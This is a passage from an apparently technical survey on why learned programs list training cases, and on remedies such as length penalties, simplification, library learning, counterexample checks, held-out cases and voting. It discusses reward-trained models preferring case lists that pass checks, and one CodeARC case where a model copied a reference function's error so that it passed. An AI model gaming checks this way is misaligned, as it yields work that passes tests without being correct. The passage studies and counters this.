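| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic deaths by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant, and the mushroom result is based on only ten pairs. But people did not clearly prefer the shorter rule in any of the four subjects.

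Some of the preference came from misreading "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" can mean people who are either friends or colleagues, so an extra condition may seem to widen a rule when it narrows it. The researchers repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions on this point. The correlation for cities disappeared, while the one for mushrooms fell only to 0.28.

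Longer rules can also be more informative. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but adding its size, tusks and large ears describes the animal more fully. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. In a 2011 experiment with 100 students, larger models seemed easier to understand when the subject was familiar, and smaller ones when it was not.

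These findings offer little support for lists of cases, because the longer rules in the study added conditions to a single description, whereas the ten-case program adds whole alternatives. The findings give more reason to worry about reviewers. When the researchers showed people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, only the first figure influenced their judgments. A clause written to fit one train is right every time on the training examples, so a reader who ignores how many trains it covers may trust it more than a general rule with a few exceptions.

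Very short programs can also be hard to follow. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which driving directions tell the driver to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. The instruction might be the shortest description of the route, but a driver would do better with a longer list of turns. Domingos's case for simplicity as a goal in itself is therefore a case for programs that people can understand, and the number of symbols in a program is only a rough measure of how easy it is to understand.

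### Reviewing code written by language models

Software teams face the same problem when an AI agent submits a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews before accepting. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of those written by people. Reasons for rejection included size and causes unrelated to the code, such as someone else having already made the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Ehsani and colleagues in which maintainers merged larger agent-written changes less often.

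It is less clear that agents' changes are unusually large. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written code is wordier, but finds that studies disagree about whether AI pull requests are larger than human ones. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents changed slightly fewer lines on average, but the difference was negligible. Some changes may also be large because the task requires it, so the link between size and rejection doesn't show how much of the code was unnecessary or how much the extra length hindered reviewers.

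*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) found that the complexity of model-written code had no significant effect on whether beginners understood it. They understood the code in 52 of 160 tasks (32.5%), and failed more often when it contained bugs. Even when they understood what the code was supposed to do, they understood the code itself only 42% of the time.

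## How well length penalties, simplification and stronger checks work

Waiting until review to catch an oversized program takes a lot of work. Developers can act earlier by lowering the score of long programs, shortening a program once the learner has found it, improving the vocabulary, strengthening the check, or letting several programs vote.

### Subtracting a penalty for size

The most direct remedy is to score each answer as

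reward = pass − λ × size

where pass is 1 or 0, size is the number of literals, and λ (lambda) is the price of one literal. A failed answer scores 0 whatever its size.

For the model that finds the three-literal red-car rule one time in ten and can always write a ten-literal list, searching for the rule has an expected reward of 0.1 × (1 − 3λ), and listing has a reward of 1 − 10λ. Searching has the higher expected reward only if 0.1 − 0.3λ > 1 − 10λ, which means λ must be above 0.9/9.7, or about 0.093.

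At that price the list scores 0.07 and the rule 0.72. But a correct rule with 11 literals scores 1 − 11 × 0.093, or about −0.02, which is worse than a wrong answer. The price depends on how hard the rule is to find and how long the list is:

| Searches that find the rule | Eastbound trains | λ must exceed | Longest correct rule that still beats failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.014 | 72 literals |
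| 50% | 10 | 0.059 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.093 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.099 | 10 |
| 10% | 16 | 0.057 | 17 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.009 | 110 |

The length penalty has to be highest on tasks where the model rarely finds the rule, and those tasks often have long rules. More examples help because they make a list of the examples longer without lengthening the rule. With only two eastbound trains, no length penalty works because the list is shorter than the rule.

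A much smaller penalty can still be useful once the model finds the rule often. Suppose all 20 answers in a training group pass, and ten are rules and ten are lists. Without a penalty, the model learns nothing from this group. With any positive λ, Group Relative Policy Optimization gives each rule +1 and each list −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ.

Penalising the length of a model's reasoning is different from penalising the length of its program, because a model can reason briefly and still write a program that lists cases, or reason at length and write a short rule.

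### Parsimony pressure in genetic programming

Researchers in genetic programming have used size penalties, called parsimony pressure, for decades. A fixed penalty is awkward because score differences between programs change during a run. In the 1990s, Byoung-Tak Zhang and Heinz Mühlenbein proposed a penalty that adapts as the run goes on.

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *CES-480 Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, connected the growth of programs to Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology. If programs become parents in proportion to their scores, and recombination does not change the average size by itself, then

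expected change in average size = Cov(size, score) / average score

The covariance, Cov, is positive when larger programs tend to score higher. Subtracting c × size from every score changes the numerator to Cov(size, score) − c × Var(size), where Var is the variance, so growth stops when c = Cov(size, score) / Var(size).

Suppose half the programs have 10 nodes and score 4, and the other half have 20 nodes and score 6. The covariance of size and score is 5 and the average score is 5, so the average size should rise by 1, from 15 to 16. The variance of size is 25, so c is 5/25, or 0.2. The penalty is then 2 for the small programs and 4 for the large ones. Both end up with a score of 2, and the expected average size stays at 15.

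This calculation controls average size precisely, but it doesn't account for why the larger programs scored higher. The penalty cancels their advantage even if the extra ten nodes were useful.

Terence Soule and James Foster (1998) reported that parsimony pressure, a penalty on program size, makes genetic programming perform worse in many cases. They traced the poor averages to "failed" populations, which lowered the average even though the penalty worked in other populations. One plausible cause is that the penalty outweighs the small improvements available early in a run, so selection favours tiny programs that do almost nothing.

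More recent results are also discouraging. Sambo (2021) concluded that experiments with a competing method, which judges a program's complexity by its running time, "question the overall benefits of bloat control".

### Using size only to break ties

A learner can avoid choosing λ by ranking programs by their errors and using size only to break ties. A correct 11-literal rule then always ranks above any incorrect rule. *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) used this ranking to select parents in genetic programming. In two experiments, it made programs smaller while their scores stayed good, particularly when combined with a limit on syntax tree depth. *Lexi2* (2022) adds a similar tie-break to lexicase selection, which compares programs on one test case at a time.

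When used as a reward for a language model, this ranking has the same weakness as a tiny λ. It puts the rule above the list, but a model that finds the rule only one time in ten still gets far more reward on average by listing.

A length penalty works better for choosing among programs a model has already written. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding the rule, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The learner can then pick the three-literal rule over any ten-literal list, however many such lists the model wrote.

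Wrong labels cause a different problem, because a learner that ranks programs by errors first will add any number of literals to remove one error. Suppose someone has mistakenly recorded three trains without red cars as eastbound. The red-car rule has three literals and makes three errors. A learner could remove the errors by adding three clauses, each with a conclusion and four conditions that fit one of these trains. The new program has 18 literals and no errors, so it ranks first, although the added clauses may misclassify new trains. Under the size-plus-errors score, where lower is better, the short rule scores 6 and the longer program scores 18.

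Results in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* fit this account. Its 37 tasks include one with 20% noise in the data and several based on real drugs, genes and word relations. Programs chosen by size plus errors averaged about 85% accuracy, compared with about 78% for those chosen by errors first. Hocquette and Cropper found the opposite in their 25 domains. Neither comparison separates the effect of noise from the other differences between tasks.

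A more exact measure of description length did not help with noise. Sharma and colleagues added between 10% and 50% random noise to the labels of 30 data sets and found no statistically significant difference between their minimum message length (MML) score and a score that adds size and errors. They suspect that their prior set the expected accuracy of rules too high.

### Deleting parts of a finished program

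Simplification after learning changes the program a search produces without changing the search itself. In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) tested it on about 900 evolved programs for 24 exercises from introductory programming courses, all of them correct on every training case. The programs were in Push, a language whose instructions can appear in any order, so a program still runs after one is removed.

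The procedure is a loop:

1. Delete or disable a few randomly chosen parts of the program.
2. Run the shorter program on all the training cases.
3. Keep the change if every result has the same error as before, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, for 10,000 steps in total.

Helmuth and colleagues simplified each program 100 times with each of five versions of the procedure. The programs typically shrank to half their original size or less. The table covers all the simplified programs, and "correct" means correct on every held-out case.

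| Before simplification | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on some held-out cases | 53,787 (34%) | 102,617 (66%) |
| Correct | 289,265 (99%) | 3,735 (1%) |

The share of correct programs rose from 65% to 76%. Easy exercises dominate these percentages because some exercises contributed 100 programs and others only one or two.

This simplification procedure preserves a program's answers only on the training cases, so it can correct mistakes on other inputs. Algebraic simplification can't do this because it never changes a program's answers.

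For example, suppose the program learned from the earlier table of eight train descriptions is "red, long and roofed, or red, short and open". Deleting "long" and "roofed" changes none of the five known answers, because no westbound train in the table is red. The second half is then unnecessary, and deleting it leaves the red-car rule.

A list of names can't be improved this way. Deleting any of its ten facts leaves an eastbound train misclassified, so the procedure restores the fact.

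Among programs that were wrong at first, those that shrank below a size of about 25 were much more likely to become correct than those that stayed large. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that the large ones contain many parts fitted to individual cases. But size alone is an imperfect guide. The version of the procedure that produced the smallest programs ranked last of the five for correctness on held-out cases, although the five did not differ significantly. That version could delete unnecessary brackets, which shortens a program without removing any special cases.

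Simplification can also delete code that a program needs. One correct program for an exercise called Double Letters stayed correct in only 37 of 100 simplifications with one version of the procedure and 45 of 100 with another. The program presumably didn't need the deleted code to pass the training cases.

### Asking an agent to simplify its own program

A language model can simplify a program by rewriting it as well as by deleting parts of it. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover by experiment what each action does and how to win. The score, out of 100, depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

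Rodionov built four versions of one coding agent:

- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Code:** it also keeps a program that simulates the game.
- **Simplification:** it also receives prompts, usually between levels, to remove distinctions that the evidence doesn't require and to replace special cases with shared rules.
- **Verification:** it also receives a fixed structure for the program and tools that replay its recorded actions. The simulated screen must match the real one in all 4,096 cells after each action.

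| OpenAI model and reasoning effort | Text | Code | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Simplification raised the score over code alone by 3.4 to 8.4 points in three settings, but lowered it by 2.9 points in the weakest setting. Rodionov had anticipated that repeated rewriting might damage a program the agent only partly understood.

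With GPT-5.5, however, simplification only made up for the performance lost by keeping a program. The agent with just a written description did about as well, and used less than half as many tokens (weighted by price).

The agent played each game once per setting, so luck could explain some of these differences. On one game, the verification version with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort scored 4.8, while the simplification version scored 100. That difference alone moves the average over 25 games by 3.8 points, more than the smallest gain from simplification.

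Verification had the highest average in all four settings, but its lead over simplification ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points. Verification also changed several things at once. Rodionov didn't test verification without simplification, or simplification of a written description, so the study doesn't show how much the replay check contributed on its own.

With a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed all 183 levels without any of these measures. It scored 96.0, compared with 98.8 for verification, and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after the games became public, so its training data may have included them.

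### Learning a vocabulary from earlier tasks

A rule that is long in one vocabulary can be short in another, so some systems learn the vocabulary too. DreamCoder solves a series of tasks, looks for pieces that recur in the solutions, and turns the useful ones into named functions that later programs can call. LILO combines this kind of library learning with a language model that guides the search for solutions.

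Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, give the usual formula for what a library saves:

saving = the sum, over all functions h in the library, of |h| × occ(h)

Here |h| is the size of the function and occ(h) is the number of past solutions that contain it, excluding those where it appears only inside another library function. Even finding the single best function is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

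The rule "the train has a long carriage with two wheels and another with three wheels" has seven literals. A function for "has a long carriage with N wheels" reduces it to three: the conclusion and two calls. Defining the function takes four literals, so it would not shorten the program within this one task. If the function already exists from earlier tasks, the rule becomes as short as the red-car rule. With λ at 0.093, its reward rises from 0.35 to 0.72. Under the size-plus-errors score, it can beat the empty program with four eastbound trains instead of eight.

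Learning the vocabulary from earlier tasks also means that the learner chooses its language before seeing the labels, as it should, so no function in the vocabulary can be a disguised list of the current task's eastbound trains. But the quality of the library depends on the earlier solutions, and if those were lists, the recurring pieces may be parts of lists. Each new function also makes more short programs possible, which raises the chance that a wrong one fits by luck.

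A library can also suit past tasks better than future ones. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build patterns on a ten-by-ten grid and let them save any intermediate pattern for later use. In one of two experiments, the targets came in groups of four that shared a hidden component. After the first target in a group, that component has occurred only once, so the formula values it less than the complete solution, which is larger. An attempt to compress future tasks better explained people's choices. Neither compression of past tasks nor programs written by GPT-5.2 matched their choices.

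### Searching for a case that the program gets wrong

A stronger check supplies evidence that the examples lacked, whereas the earlier remedies change which program the learner prefers. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the learner proposes a program and a checker searches for an input that the program gets wrong. The learner adds that input and its correct answer to the examples, then tries again.

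*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind built from 1,114 Python functions. A model gets ten input-output pairs from a hidden function. It may request outputs for other inputs it chooses, up to 30 examples in total, and may submit a program to the checker twice. The checker runs two testing tools that search for inputs on which the program and the hidden function give different outputs.

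The first program from OpenAI's o3-mini fitted all ten original examples in 67.6% of the problems but passed the checker in only 38.9%, so more than two in five of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong. Allowing more submissions improved the results of all four models tested this way. Raising the limit on examples from 10 to 30 also increased o3-mini's success rate from 51.3% to 56.1%.

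A learner that writes lists can respond to a counterexample by adding an entry. In the table of eight train descriptions, two counterexamples would be enough to correct the list of eastbound descriptions. With 30 yes/no attributes, however, about 537 million descriptions include a red car, so adding one entry per counterexample would never complete the list in practice.

This method needs a source of correct outputs for new inputs. CodeARC has the hidden function for this, but an Excel user would have to judge each case. The search can also miss mistakes, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output.

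A reference program can also have faults. In one CodeARC problem, the hidden function tested whether all the items in a list were different. A model's first program compared the items in pairs and fitted the examples. The checker rejected it because the hidden function stopped with an error on certain kinds of item and the model's program didn't. The model then rewrote its program to fail in the same way and passed, though many users would have preferred the first version.

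### Choosing better examples and holding some back

An experimenter who knows which mistakes are likely can choose examples in advance to expose them. Contrastive examples are pairs that are nearly identical but have different labels. Suppose a red, long, roofed train goes east and an otherwise identical blue one goes west. Of the six rules that require one of these three attributes to be present or absent, only "red" fits both trains. If the westbound train is blue, short and open instead, "red", "long" and "roofed" all fit.

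Both pairs rule out three quarters of the 256 possible labellings. The contrastive pair is more useful because it rules out more of the simple candidates, so its advantage depends on knowing which attributes people or models might confuse. Wrong rules can still pass contrast cases. In INDUCTION's contrastive task, most of the short formulas that passed still failed on new worlds.

Held-out selection needs no such knowledge. The learner writes several programs from some of the examples, and the experimenter keeps the one that does best on the rest. A program that is wrong about 10% of trains has a 12% chance of getting all the held-out trains right if there are 20, and a 1% chance if there are 44. As with training examples, a perfect score is weaker evidence that a program is correct if the learner submitted many candidates.

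A verifier can apply the same idea during training by running each program on held-out trains, which don't appear in the prompt. A program that only lists names labels all of these trains "not eastbound", so it fails if any of them goes east. With ten random trains, half of which go east on average, it passes about one time in 1,000. The renaming check also rejects this kind of program, but held-out trains catch many faulty programs that refer only to attributes as well.

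Holding out examples leaves fewer to learn from. With only five, as in the text-editing tasks, holding out two could leave too few to infer the rule from. Held-out examples from the same source as the rest will also have the same gaps in coverage.

### Letting several programs vote

When several programs fit the examples, a learner can combine their answers instead of choosing one. Suppose three programs are each wrong about 10% of new trains and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two programs are wrong, which happens for 2.8% of trains. If all three are wrong about the same trains, the error rate stays at 10%.

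*Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* applies this to Popper, which finds a series of better programs on the way to its final answer. The method saves each program that equals or improves on the best score so far and gives it a weight proportional to

(share of training examples it gets right)² × e^(−0.0017 × cost)

where cost is size plus errors. The combined program labels a case positive if programs with at least half the total weight do.

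Size barely affects this vote. A three-literal rule gets only about 1% more weight than a ten-literal program when both fit every example. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs far more strongly.

The researchers ran the method on 37 tasks with three ways of scoring programs. Of these 111 combinations, voting significantly improved accuracy in 45 and lowered it in three. The average gain was about four points, but nearly all of it came from one scoring rule:

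| How Popper scored programs | Average gain from voting | Accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, then size | 0.2 points | 78% |
| Size plus errors | 0.5 | 85% |
| Missed positives, then false positives, then size | 11.8 | 71% |

With the third rule, Popper's final program often did worse on new cases than one it had found earlier. This rarely happened with the other two rules. Voting made up most of the loss, but scoring programs by size plus errors instead of using the third rule would have helped more.

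The study also tested whether combining equally good programs helps. Saving several programs with the same best score, instead of one, changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 points. Popper's equally good programs may have made mostly the same mistakes.

Voting adds less than 1% to the computing time, but to understand the result, a person has to read every program and its weight. Voting also can't help if the programs share a fault. For example, ten different programs that just list the names of eastbound trains would all label a new train "not eastbound".

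### What gets past each remedy

The remedies differ most in how they treat three kinds of bad program that fit all the examples: a list of names, a list of detailed descriptions, and a short rule that fits by luck.

| Remedy | List of names | List of descriptions | Short wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size penalty | discourages it if λ is high enough | same | favours it |
| Size as a tie-break | rejects it if the learner also finds a shorter program that fits | same | favours it |
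| Simplification | no effect | can turn it into a rule | little effect |
| Learned vocabulary | can make the true rule shorter than the list | same | can make a wrong rule shorter too |
| Renaming check | rejects it | accepts it | accepts it |
| Counterexample search | rejects it | rejects it if the search finds a case it gets wrong | same |
| Held-out cases | almost always rejects it | rejects it if its errors are common enough | same |
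| Voting | outvotes it if most other programs are right | same | same |

Only counterexamples and held-out cases can reject a short wrong rule because of its mistakes, and both depend on trying the right inputs.
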